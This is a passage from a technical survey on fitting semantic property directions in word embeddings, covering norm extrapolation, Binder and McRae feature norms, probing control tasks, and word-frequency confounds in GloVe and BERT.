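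The free scale offers a possible explanation. The cosine in J_d ignores the length of f, so f can shrink along the seed direction without increasing J_d. If f is a tiny multiple of d, and c and b are zero, J_d is zero and J_f is almost zero. The total loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero without f using the ratings. FIT+SD would then behave much like SEED, and in 11 of the 15 pairings for which Erk and Apidianaki list results, the two methods' accuracies differ by no more than 0.04. A value of c near zero would also produce large errors in the predicted ratings, consistent with the reported 89.6.

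Adding the seed words doesn't remove this solution, but it may keep the optimiser away from it. Suppose f points along the seed direction, and the projections of the 40 rated words have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the ratings. The best value of c is then 0. Now add six seed words, three with ratings of 2.5 that project to 3, and three with ratings of −2.5 that project to −3. The best c becomes

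(6 × 2.5 × 3) / (40 + 6 × 2.5²) = 45 / 77.5 = 0.58

With c at 0.58, converting back to ratings no longer magnifies errors enormously, so the ratings can adjust the direction while the predictions stay in a sensible range. On this account, the target determines the direction in the free dimensions, and the seed words keep the scale stable.

The extended measure would then exaggerate the difference between the two methods. If FIT+SD scatters the held-out words far beyond the training words, it benefits little from the mixed pairs, while FIT+S benefits fully. The 15-point lead of FIT+S (0.80 against 0.65) could correspond to a lead of only about 5 points on held-out pairs.

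The later experiments may support this explanation. Neu and colleagues say their combined method uses ratings and seed directions, and they don't mention seed words, yet its extended accuracy of 0.779 is much closer to that of FIT+S than to that of FIT+SD. If they did leave out the seed words, something else in their implementation must have solved the problem. But they may have used FIT+S and described it briefly.

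Fixing c at 1 would test the explanation directly. A zero direction would then have a squared error of about 1 per word instead of a perfect fit, so f could no longer shrink toward zero without increasing the error. If FIT+SD then matched FIT+S on pairs of held-out words, the seed words would have helped mainly by fixing the scale.

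## Regression on hundreds or thousands of rated words

Psychologists often have ratings for far more words than the fifty or so in each of Grand and colleagues' lists. But Snefjella and Blank (2021) point out in *Computational Estimation of Lexical Semantic Norms* that most properties have ratings for only 1,000 to 10,000 words, while an English speaker knows about 40,000. Predicting the missing ratings from the existing ones is called norm extrapolation. Studies of it help show how well directions fitted without seed words perform with more ratings, or with a ridge penalty that keeps the weights small.

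### Extending norms to unrated words

The early methods predicted ratings without fitting a direction. In 2012, Bestgen and Vincze predicted a word's rating by averaging the ratings of its nearest neighbours in a space built from school texts. Using 953 rated words, they got predictions that correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence, 0.56 for arousal (how much emotion a word stirs up) and 0.60 for dominance (how much control it suggests).

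*How useful are corpus-based methods for extrapolating psycholinguistic variables?* (Mandera, Keuleers and Brysbaert, 2015) compared nearest neighbours with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, in four kinds of word space. Nearest neighbours in a word2vec space did best, with correlations of 0.80 for concreteness, 0.72 for the age at which people learn a word, 0.69 for valence, 0.60 for dominance and 0.48 for arousal. The largest English collections of ratings at the time covered 13,915 words for valence, arousal and dominance, and more than 30,000 for concreteness and age of learning. Hollis, Westbury and Lefsrud (2017) used word2vec vectors to extrapolate valence, arousal, dominance and concreteness to 78,286 words, and released resources for extending them to three million words and short phrases.

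If a word's rating can be predicted accurately from the ratings of its nearest neighbours, then words with similar vectors have similar ratings. This is only indirect evidence for a property direction, because the ratings may not rise steadily along a line.

The low correlations for arousal are partly due to unreliable ratings. *Predicting Lexical Norms* (Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues, 2018) reports a reliability of 0.69 for the English arousal ratings, which come from about 20 people per word, and 0.97 for the Dutch ones, which come from 64 people. The paper's predictions of arousal correlated with the ratings at 0.69 in English and 0.84 in Dutch, or 0.83 and 0.85 after correcting for unreliability.

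### How many rated words are enough

*Predicting Lexical Norms Using a Word Association Corpus*, an earlier Dutch study by Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues, fitted directions by ordinary linear regression, with no seed words and no penalty. The study placed 3,788 words in a 30-dimensional space, fitted each direction to a random sample of between 50 and 500 words, and tested it on the rest. This was repeated 200 times for each sample size. Accuracy improved a lot when the sample grew from 50 to 100 words, but little beyond 200.

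The least-squares theory from the section on underdetermined fits accounts for this curve. If the best possible direction explains a share P of the variance in the ratings, a direction fitted to n words in d dimensions should have a correlation on new words of roughly

P / √(P + (1 − P) d / (n − d − 1))

The table shows this formula's results for the Dutch data, with P taken from the study's regressions on all the words. The results for 200 words are within 0.01 of the reported ones.

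| Property | 50 words (calculated) | 100 words (calculated) | 200 words (calculated) | 200 words (reported) | 500 words (calculated) | Fit to all words (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Concreteness | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Dominance | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Arousal | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
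| Age of acquisition | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Two hundred words were enough because the space had only 30 dimensions, which gives more than six words per coefficient. At that ratio, fitting to noise adds about 18% to the error that would remain even with the best direction. Without a ridge penalty, keeping the increase that small would take about 2,000 rated words in 300-dimensional GloVe and about 6,800 in BERT-large. Adding the penalty or reducing the number of dimensions would lower these numbers.

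The Dutch space also had an advantage over GloVe because its vectors came from a task in which people gave the first words that came to mind. The vectors are therefore evidence about people's associations, not about what a model learns from text. In the 2018 study, Vankrunkelsven and colleagues used nearest neighbours to compare the two kinds of data on the same 2,831 Dutch words. The correlation for valence was 0.91 with associations and 0.78 with text, and for dominance it was 0.84 and 0.66. For concreteness it was 0.87 with both.

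### The Binder norms

In 2016, Jeffrey Binder and colleagues published ratings of 535 words (434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives) on 65 properties, each of which they linked to a known kind of processing in the brain. The properties include colour, shape, pain, time, social content and anger. Raters judged how relevant each property was to a word, for example to what degree the word names something you can easily see. "Raspberry" scored 4.6 for vision and 0.0 for motion, while "mosquito" scored 2.9 for vision and 3.6 for motion. Each scale therefore runs from absent to strong rather than between two opposites, with "bright" and "dark" as separate properties.

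The norms are a good test of regression because they cover so many properties but only 535 words. *Extrapolating Binder Style Word Embeddings to New Words* (Turton, Vinson and Smith, 2020) predicted the ratings from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. It used 100 random splits, each with about 508 words for training and the other 27 for testing.

| Method | Mean R² on held-out words |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.03 |
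| Ridge regression | 0.29 |
| Random forest | 0.41 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.61 |

Plain regression had an R² of 0.03, barely better than predicting the mean, although there were more training words than weights to fit. Good directions could still exist. In theory, fitting 300 weights to 508 words multiplies the unavoidable error by about 2.4, so R² would be about this low even if the best direction explained about 60% of the variance. In the idealised case, a well-chosen ridge penalty should then raise R² to about 0.37. Turton and colleagues got 0.29 with ridge regression, but they don't say in their description of the method how they set the penalty.

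The neural network's 0.61 isn't evidence for a direction either, because a network can fit nonlinear functions of the coordinates. Its lead over ridge regression may come partly from this and partly from a poorly chosen ridge penalty.

Later work chooses the penalty more carefully. Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, screened 3,056 articles and assembled psychNorms, a collection of 292 norms in 27 categories that includes the Binder ratings. They used ridge regression to predict the numerical norms from ten kinds of text vectors, ten built from behaviour such as word associations, and six built from brain recordings and eye movements. They chose the penalty by nested cross-validation, in which an inner round selects it using only the training words and an outer round tests the result on held-out words.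 They skipped any test set with fewer than 20 words.

Vectors built from behaviour predicted the norms about as well as text vectors, and sometimes better, despite being trained on far less data. They also held extra information about agency and some emotional, social and moral properties. This agrees with the Dutch results, where text did worst relative to associations on valence, arousal and dominance.

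### Properties that text predicts badly

Accuracy varies a great deal across the 65 Binder properties. In Turton and colleagues' study, the neural network reached an R² of about 0.8 for some properties but only about 0.3 for slowness, and movement towards or away from a person was also hard to predict. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (Carter, Keller and Hoffman, 2025) reviews similar results from other groups. Models usually predict social, causal and cognitive properties better than sensory ones. Among the sensory properties, several studies predicted colour and shape well but brightness, darkness and speed badly.

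One explanation is that a single vector per word averages over all the word's uses and so loses details that matter in only some of them. Carter and colleagues tested this by giving BERT a noun either alone or in a phrase that pointed to the property, such as "the brightness of charcoal". They predicted shape very well and brightness modestly, and the added context improved neither prediction.

Carter and colleagues describe another study in which a different kind of context helped. Turton's group averaged BERT vectors over 250 sentences per word and predicted ratings better than with fixed vectors. Ten handpicked sentences that used the word in the sense people had rated worked better still. Choosing sentences this way makes the vector and the rating refer to the same sense of the word, whereas "the brightness of charcoal" only names a property that the vector may not contain.

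The word list may also be part of the problem. Carter and colleagues note that the Binder list has many words for which brightness hardly matters, such as "chair", or makes no sense, such as "advantage". If most words have ratings near zero, there is little variation to predict. Joseph and Morgan found that seed directions also tend to be less accurate when variation is low.

Some properties may lack a stable rating. In *Multilingual prediction of semantic norms with language models*, Peng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) had at least 30 Chinese speakers rate translations of each of the 535 words. Across the 59 properties they compared, the Chinese and English ratings correlated at 0.596 on average. The correlation was above 0.75 for shape, colour and pleasantness, and near zero for surprise and for movement away. Models trained on one language and tested on the other tended to do best on the properties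 where the two groups of people agreed most, and worst where they agreed least.

Peng and colleagues also asked language models for ratings directly, and GPT-4's were the most accurate. This approach doesn't require finding a direction, but the published ratings may have been in the models' training data. Fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model on ratings, can be even more accurate. In a thesis, Hubert Plisiecki reports correlations of up to 0.95 for emotional properties of unseen English words. Fine-tuning changes the vectors, so these correlations are weak evidence about directions in the original space.

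### Eight animacy directions

The best evidence that ratings alone can produce a good direction in GloVe comes from animacy ratings of nouns. Joshua VanArsdall and Janell Blunt collected ratings of 1,200 concrete nouns on six aspects of animacy and combined these into two broader scores for mental and physical animacy. Neu and colleagues fitted a direction to each of these eight measures, using their ranking loss and no seed words. They used five-fold cross-validation, so each fit had 960 training words for 300 dimensions.

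| Property | Order accuracy, held-out pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Living or non-living | 0.791 | 0.788 |
| Ability to think | 0.780 | 0.809 |
| Ability to reproduce | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Similarity to a person | 0.779 | 0.801 |
| Goal-directedness | 0.796 | 0.800 |
| Likelihood of moving | 0.764 | 0.740 |
| Mental animacy (combined) | 0.811 | 0.808 |
| Physical animacy (combined) | 0.794 | 0.808 |

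These eight successes are not independent, because the two combined scores are calculated from the other six, and a direction that separates animals and people from objects would do fairly well on all eight.

The fits seem to have avoided overfitting. Extended order accuracy was never more than 0.005 above plain order accuracy. If the directions had matched the training words' ratings exactly, a correlation of 0.8 would imply an extended accuracy of about 0.85, but Neu and colleagues measured about 0.79. The directions must therefore order the training words only about as well as new ones.

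### Why a thousand style ratings were not enough

Erk and Apidianaki had about as many ratings for style, but their plain FIT method still did poorly. With GloVe embeddings, its extended order accuracy was 0.59 on complexity and 0.53 on formality. The seed directions, each built from five word pairs, scored 0.74 and 0.73.

A lack of ratings can't explain this, because there were roughly three training words for every unknown. The best possible direction is also at least as good as the seed direction. For normally distributed scores, an accuracy of 0.74 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68, which explains 47% of the variance. If the best direction explained no more than that, ordinary least squares on the 928 or so training words for complexity should still order about 69% of held-out pairs correctly. The same calculation gives 68% for formality.

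Bad data is also an unlikely cause. Erk and Apidianaki kept only words on which raters agreed fairly closely, and the seed directions matched the same ratings well using the same vectors. In the 2026 study by Neu, Dillon and Erk described in the previous section, FIT also failed on 1,200 nouns rated for animacy, while a loss that compares words in pairs succeeded.

The remaining possible causes are the loss and the optimiser. With a free scale c, as explained earlier, the FIT loss is lowest at a useless all-zero solution and is the same for a direction and its reverse. Some of the fits probably came out reversed, since adding the seeds as rated words lowered accuracy on formality to 0.37, well below chance. But reversal can't be the whole explanation, because dividing by a negative c when converting projections to ratings would correct it, and plain FIT's squared errors were still 24 for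 complexity and 397 for formality, compared with about 1 for predicting the mean.

The optimiser may have made things worse. Erk and Apidianaki don't say which one they used, and they tuned their settings only on the short object lists. The loss is a sum over words, so its gradient can be about 25 times as large with 1,000 words as with 40. Unless the optimiser adjusts for this, a step size that works on a short list can overshoot on a long one.

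If c is free, however, a better optimiser would not fix the method, because it would only get closer to zero. The loss is therefore the more likely cause of the failure. Setting c to 1 and rerunning FIT on the same splits would test this, because FIT then becomes ordinary least squares, which can be solved exactly without gradient descent. If accuracy rose to 0.68 or more, the loss or its optimisation caused the failure. If it stayed near 0.55, the style words must be much harder to fit than this argument assumes.

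### Using extrapolated ratings

Even an accurate direction gives imprecise ratings for single words. If predicted and human ratings correlate at 0.8, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the z-score scale, so a word with a predicted score of 0.5 has a 95% range from about −0.7 to 1.7. Predicted ratings are therefore too imprecise to support a claim about one particular word, but they are good enough for choosing candidate words for an experiment if people then rate the chosen words.

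Errors in predicted ratings are often systematic, so they may not average out in statistical analyses over many words. Suppose word vectors explain half the variance in each of two properties, and the unexplained halves are uncorrelated. If people's ratings of the two properties correlate at 0.3, the predicted ratings will correlate at 0.6, because the covariance is the same but each variance is halved. A psychologist who treated the predictions as real ratings would overestimate how closely the properties are related.

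Mandera and colleagues found that some extrapolation methods introduce artefacts, so studies that use extrapolated ratings could reach different conclusions from studies that use human ratings. They warned that extrapolated ratings may be of limited practical use. Hollis and colleagues observed that the errors are often related to other properties that affect how people process words, and so are not "psychologically inert". They described their own method as only a partial answer to this problem.

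Snefjella and Blank argue that psychologists should treat unrated words as missing data. The usual alternative, dropping every word that lacks a rating, has its own bias because researchers don't choose words for rating at random. Multiple imputation instead fills each gap several times with different plausible values. These values vary as much as real ratings would, and they reflect uncertainty about the fitted model. The researcher runs the analysis on each completed dataset and averages the results. If W is the average squared standard error within the m datasets and B is the variance of the estimates between them, the squared standard error of the final estimate is

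W + (1 + 1/m) B

so disagreement between the datasets widens the stated uncertainty. In the example with two properties, adding back the missing variance as independent noise returns the correlation to 0.3. The imputation model should also include the outcome of the analysis, such as reading times, because the outcome carries information about the missing ratings.

Snefjella and Blank used multiple imputation to test an earlier theory, which predicts that usefulness speeds up recognition of harmless words but slows down recognition of dangerous ones. They found this pattern with multiple imputation. The pattern was reversed with a single predicted rating per word and weaker with only the fully rated words, and neither result was significant. Agreement with a theory doesn't prove that the imputed result is right, but in simulations, where the true answer was known, the method removed the bias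 and gave confidence intervals with close to their stated coverage. Economists who extract variables such as sentiment from text face the same difficulty, and *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) also treats it as a missing-data problem. It adds that when several ready-made models have different biases, researchers can pick whichever gives the result they want.

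Multiple imputation can't correct a direction that doesn't apply to the new words. Neu and colleagues used animacy directions fitted to nouns to score verbs, then compared the scores with ratings of how intentional each verb's action is. The correlations were significant for the directions for thinking, similarity to a person, goals and mental animacy, but only between 0.19 and 0.29. Since animacy and intention are different properties, a low correlation doesn't show that the directions fail on verbs. Animacy ratings for even a few dozen of the verbs would directly test whether they do.

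## Tests with random and meaningless ratings

A method that predicts ratings might also predict meaningless numbers. A researcher can check this by rerunning the whole procedure on scrambled or invented ratings and seeing how much of the score on held-out words remains. Any score that remains doesn't come from the property. The test has to use held-out words because a method trained on a few dozen scrambled ratings fits its training words perfectly.

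### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) developed this idea for probes, which are models trained to predict a property from another model's vectors. A fitted direction is a very simple probe. The paper's main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising each word's tag.

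Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. This table gives their results, in per cent, for vectors from the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, far fewer hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have memorised much of the task.

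Memorising works here because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. But in cross-validation on rated words, each word is in either the training set or the test set. If "whale" is held out, its random rating can't be predicted from the training words, so even a very flexible method should have a pairwise order accuracy of about 0.5. A direction with an accuracy of 0.65 then has a selectivity of 0.15, which is its margin over chance.

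The control is still useful for extended pairwise order accuracy, where the usual benchmark of 0.5 is too low for fitted directions. Erk and Apidianaki's random baseline, which involved no fitting, scored 0.49. In the idealised case with 40 training words and 300 dimensions, a smallest-norm fit to scrambled ratings would score about 0.71. That is a much more demanding benchmark for their best combined method, which scored 0.80.

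### Later revisions

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard the tags are to learn from the vectors, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Their measure is the number of bits needed to send the tags to someone who already has the vectors. In one version, the sender transmits the tags in blocks, and both sides retrain the probe after each block to compress the next. The message is shorter if the probe can learn the tags from few examples. With a large network on ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the messages took 96 and 515 kilobits. A similar comparison for a property direction would show how quickly accuracy rises with the number of rated words.

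*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random tags test only the probe. Its prompting method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, although other tests suggested that the method itself could learn little. Each random tag depends on the word it is assigned to, and a word's vector usually identifies the word, so the vectors contain the information needed to learn the random tags.

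Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply the control to the vectors instead of the labels. They argue that learning a task from vectors is the same as finding information in them, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available. They compare the full vectors with a simplified version, such as one fixed vector per word that ignores context. BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate of part-of-speech information than these fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages.

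Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied a similar control to claims that language models contain maps and timelines. Averaged GloVe, word2vec or FastText vectors predicted the coordinates of places with an R² between 0.50 and 0.59. Language models did better, but mostly at putting places in the right country. To measure accuracy within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's mean from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders, so a method that identifies only the country scores zero.

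Researchers can also randomise labels in a way that preserves a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for early steps, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases reported for the main layers.

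The original definition remains in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property itself. This conclusion is too strong, because a probe that relies on a correlated property would also be selective.

### BERT and three sets of norms

Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) make the most direct challenge to fitting human norms in *Prediction is not Explanation*. They predicted three sets of norms from BERT vectors, then replaced the norms with several kinds of meaningless values.

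Two of the sets record which features people list for a word. The McRae norms cover 541 concrete nouns and 2,526 features. For "brush", people listed features such as having bristles and being used on hair. Each value is the number of people, out of 30, who named the feature. The Buchanan norms cover 4,436 words, including verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, and 3,981 features. Both tables are almost all zeros. The average McRae noun, for example, has only 13.4 of the 2,526 features. The third set is the Binder norms, in which people rated every property for every word. After removing a duplicate word and three incomplete properties, Herasimchyk and colleagues had 534 words and 62 properties.

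They used vectors from BERT's input layer, with 768 dimensions, and two methods that predict all the features at once:

- Partial least squares looks for a weighted sum of vector coordinates and a weighted sum of features that vary together as much as possible over the training words. It sets aside what this pair accounts for, finds the next pair, and stops after k pairs. It then predicts every feature from the k sums of coordinates.
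- The neural network passes the 768 coordinates to k hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and squeezes it between −1 and 1, and the network predicts every feature from these k values.

Both methods therefore compress a word's vector to k numbers before making predictions. Herasimchyk and colleagues chose k by comparing errors on training and held-out words, which gave 25 for McRae, 80 for Buchanan and 20 for Binder. Earlier work often used more. Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) tried 50, 100 and 300 in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*. On the McRae norms with k at 300, partial least squares scored 0.79 on the training words and 0.24 on held-out words. With k at 25, it scored 0.33 and 0.25 respectively, so the extra components mostly fitted noise.

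Those scores are F1 at ten, which compares a word's ten highest-scoring features with the features people listed. F1 equals twice the number of matches divided by the sum of the two lists' lengths. For a noun with 13 listed features, three matches give 6/23, or 0.26. For the Binder norms, where every property has a value, the score is instead a rank correlation.

The table gives the held-out scores for partial least squares in ten-fold cross-validation. The neural network did about as well on the real norms, with 0.23, 0.17 and 0.71.

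| Predicted values | Predicted from | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real norms | BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real norms | The norms themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled features | BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Random category labels, other features real | BERT | 0.23 | | |
| Differences in word length | BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

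Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that good predictions show only that words close together in BERT's space tend to be close together in the norms, so the two spaces have a similar shape. They don't think good predictions show that BERT's vectors contain the individual properties. To measure the similarity, they checked what share of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the norms were also nearest to its predicted features. The share was 0.37 for McRae, 0.18 for Buchanan and 0.56 for Binder.

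A follow-up, *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), makes the stronger claim that the scores for shuffled features are nearly the same as the real ones. But in all three sets, the shuffled score is only 33% to 41% of the real one.

### What the sparse norms can show

The low ceilings for McRae and Buchanan are partly due to compression. Even when the input contains the answer, 25 numbers can't preserve 2,526 features. Also, 67% of the McRae features belong to just one word, so when that word is held out, the method has no example of the feature to learn from. The ceiling of 0.27 is therefore a limit of this method on this table, and is weak evidence of how much BERT encodes. A direction for a single rated property doesn't have this problem, because it only has to predict one number per word.

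The F1 of 0.10 for shuffled McRae features is too high for features drawn with equal probability. Ten guesses among 2,526 such features would produce about 0.05 correct matches per word on average, while an F1 of 0.10 requires about 1.2. The shuffle probably left some features much more common than others, so a method could score 0.10 by guessing the most common features for every word, without using the vectors.

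The neighbour test supports this explanation. Each McRae fold has about 54 words, so if neighbours are sought within a fold, ten chosen at random would match 10/53 of the time, or 0.19. The shuffled features also scored 0.19. BERT's vectors therefore seem to have contributed nothing to the shuffled score, but they raised the score for the real norms to 0.37.

Random category labels are also a weak test. For "raven", Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" with labels such as "fruit" and "building", but kept its other features. The score averages over all the features, most of which were still correct, and BERT could still predict those from what it had learned about birds. The small drop in the score, from 0.25 to 0.23, is therefore to be expected. Scoring the category labels separately would be much more informative.

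### Correlation across properties or across words

The most serious challenge comes from a meaningless table based on word length, which scored almost as well as the real Binder norms. Each value in the table is the difference between the number of letters in a word and the number in the property's name. For "rose" and "texture", it is 3.

The result depends on whether researchers correlate predicted and actual values across the properties for each word or across the words for each property. Utsumi (2018), in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, reported both for the Binder norms. Herasimchyk and colleagues don't state which one they used, but they describe the measure as comparing rankings of features, and they attribute the high score to many features having equal ranks. Both statements fit a correlation across properties for each word.

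A method scores higher on that kind of correlation if it predicts which properties generally have high values. The table shows this for three words and three properties.

| | Pain | Texture | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Rose | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Subway | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 2.7 | 8.7 |

Suppose a method ignores the word and always predicts the means in the last row. It ranks the three properties perfectly for "car" and "rose", and its rank correlation for "subway" is 0.5, so its average score is 0.83. But it can't rank the words on any property, such as "pain", because it predicts the same value of that property for all three words.

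The same shortcut works with more data. For the 17 Binder words that Utsumi lists as examples and the names of all 65 properties, predicting the means gives an average rank correlation of about 0.6. The properties rank differently for long words than for short ones, so the figure for the full list of words may be lower.

The neighbour test again suggests that the vectors contributed little. BERT's predictions of length differences scored 0.30, compared with 0.19 for random matching and 0.95 for predicting the table from itself. That is about a seventh of the way from chance to the ceiling, whereas the score for the real Binder norms was halfway. BERT's vectors may contain some information about word length, but much less than a correlation of 0.71 suggests.

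The ceiling for length differences is also odd. All words of the same length have identical rows in the table, so 20 components should reproduce it almost exactly. Yet the rank correlation between the table and its own predictions was only 0.73, which suggests that the measure handles this table badly.

Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) ran a clearer test with the real Binder ratings in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*. They also used partial least squares, and they replaced the word vectors with random ones as a control.

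| Vectors | Correlation across properties | Correlation across words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random | 0.20 | −0.01 |

Random vectors contain no information about the words, but they still score 0.20 across properties because the method learns each property's mean. Predicting the means alone would score around 0.4 or 0.5, judging by the explained variance that Chersoni and colleagues report, but fitting the random vectors adds noise, which lowers the score. Across words, the random vectors score zero, while BERT still scores 0.77.

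Herasimchyk and colleagues are therefore right that a high rank correlation computed across properties can be meaningless. But the 0.77 is good evidence that BERT's vectors contain information about individual properties, and the length result doesn't show otherwise.

Scoring a single property direction across words avoids the problem, except with extended pairwise order accuracy. The property's mean is the same for every word, so it can't help order the words, and any correct order has to come from differences between their vectors.

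A weaker version of the point about similar shapes still holds. A method could predict "taste" well by recognising which words are foods, without distinguishing a strongly flavoured food from a bland one, and this would work across words too. Subtracting group means, as Barenholtz does, would show whether the method also orders the foods correctly. Shuffling the ratings separately within the foods and within the other words would show how much of the score comes from group membership alone.

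### Controls for a single property direction

**Scrambled ratings.** The researcher shuffles the ratings among the words, repeats the whole procedure, including any choice of settings, and scores the result on held-out words. The researcher should do this many times because scores vary a lot on short lists. With 50 words in five folds, the average order accuracy of a scrambled run has a standard deviation of about 0.055, so roughly one run in 40 would exceed 0.61 by chance. If the average across runs is well above 0.5 on pairs of held-out words, that would point to a mistake, such as choosing the settings on the test words.

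For a direction that combines ratings with seed words, the test scrambles the ratings and keeps the real seeds. The resulting score measures how well the seeds do without useful ratings, and the real score minus this one is what the ratings add.

**Random seed words.** Comparing the real seed words with several hundred random sets shows whether their direction correlates with the ratings more strongly than an arbitrary one. Shuffling the ratings doesn't test this because it treats the words as unrelated, whereas similar animals have similar vectors and often similar ratings. If a list contains birds and large mammals, for example, almost any direction that separates the two groups will correlate with size. The random words should match the real seeds in part of speech and frequency. The researcher should ignore the sign of a random direction's correlation, since the direction has no meaningful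 high end.

This control would also help explain Erk and Apidianaki's results. If their combined method did nearly as well with random seeds, the seeds would mainly be stabilising the fit, and their meaning would matter little.

A danger direction should predict danger ratings much better than it predicts the same animals' ratings on a property that has little to do with danger, such as wetness. Researchers can also use word length, which needs no raters. Fitting a new direction to the number of letters in each name shows how well the method predicts a quantity that varies systematically but has nothing to do with danger. If that direction does nearly as well on held-out words as the danger direction, the researcher should check whether the dangerous animals on the list happen to have shorter or more common names.

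## Comparison with word frequency in GloVe, BERT and RoBERTa

For formality and complexity, word frequency is the strongest baseline to compare with a property direction. "Help" is both simpler and much more common than "assist", and many other pairs follow the same pattern. A direction that sorted words only by rarity would therefore agree fairly well with human ratings of style. Researchers need to know how much better a property direction does, and whether anything besides frequency explains the improvement.

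### Frequency as a predictor of style

People mostly meet rare words in formal or technical writing, so rarity is a good clue to style. Early programs for detecting formality used word length, frequency, and typical prefixes and suffixes. *RALS* (2026), a set of resources for simplifying Romanian text, still uses frequency as the first feature in a ridge regression that predicts a word's complexity. Simple models of this kind were among the best in a 2024 competition on predicting complexity in several languages.

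Niu and Carpuat (2017) later derived directions from word vectors in *Discovering Stylistic Variations in Distributional Vector Space Models via Lexical Paraphrases*. They compared the vectors of paraphrases to separate style from meaning, and used the result to predict formality.

### How frequency gets into a direction

Word vectors also encode how common a word is. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) scores each word by its average cosine with female words such as "she" and "daughter", minus its average cosine with male words such as "he" and "son". This score equals the dot product of the word's unit-length vector with a seed direction built from unit-length seed vectors, so the paper's findings also apply to seed directions.

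In GloVe, the 3,000 or so most frequent words tended to score as male and rarer words as female. To find out why, the researchers shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia and trained new vectors. Shuffling left word frequencies unchanged but removed the context, and with it any information about gender. Frequent words still scored as male, probably because "he" occurs 11.8 million times in this corpus and "she" only 3.5 million times. A measure based directly on how often words occur together showed no clear dependence on frequency.

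A companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), found that the two main directions of variation among word vectors closely follow frequency. The researchers also deleted sentences containing "he" until the word occurred only about 10,000 times, while "she" stayed almost as common as before. In the resulting GloVe vectors, "war" and "battle" could score as more female than "hostess". Wealth scores based on "rich" and "poor" shifted similarly. These tests used one seed word at each end. Averaging several seeds may weaken the effect but can't remove it if the seeds at one end are consistently rarer.

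A simplified model shows why. Suppose a word's vector is m + φu, where m reflects its meaning, φ is the logarithm of its frequency, and u is a frequency direction at right angles to all the meaning parts. If the formal and informal seeds differ on average by Δm in meaning and Δφ in log frequency, the seed direction is Δm + Δφ u. A word's dot product with it is

m · Δm + φ Δφ |u|²

If the formal seeds are ten times rarer than the informal ones, Δφ is −1 in base-10 logarithms, and every tenfold drop in a word's frequency raises its formality score by |u|². The second term is zero only if the two sets of seeds are equally common. Erk and Apidianaki's seed pairs for style include "work" and "employment", "test" and "verify", and "highest" and "paramount". In all ten of their pairs, the simpler or less formal word is probably more common, so their seed directions are likely to include a frequency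 component.

The amount of frequency information also depends on the model and its training text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that FastText vectors trained on web text follow word frequency more closely than those trained on Wikipedia. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that frequency is easiest to read from the early layers of BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and eight newer models, while properties such as valence and concreteness are easiest to read from later layers.

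### Choosing between two paraphrases

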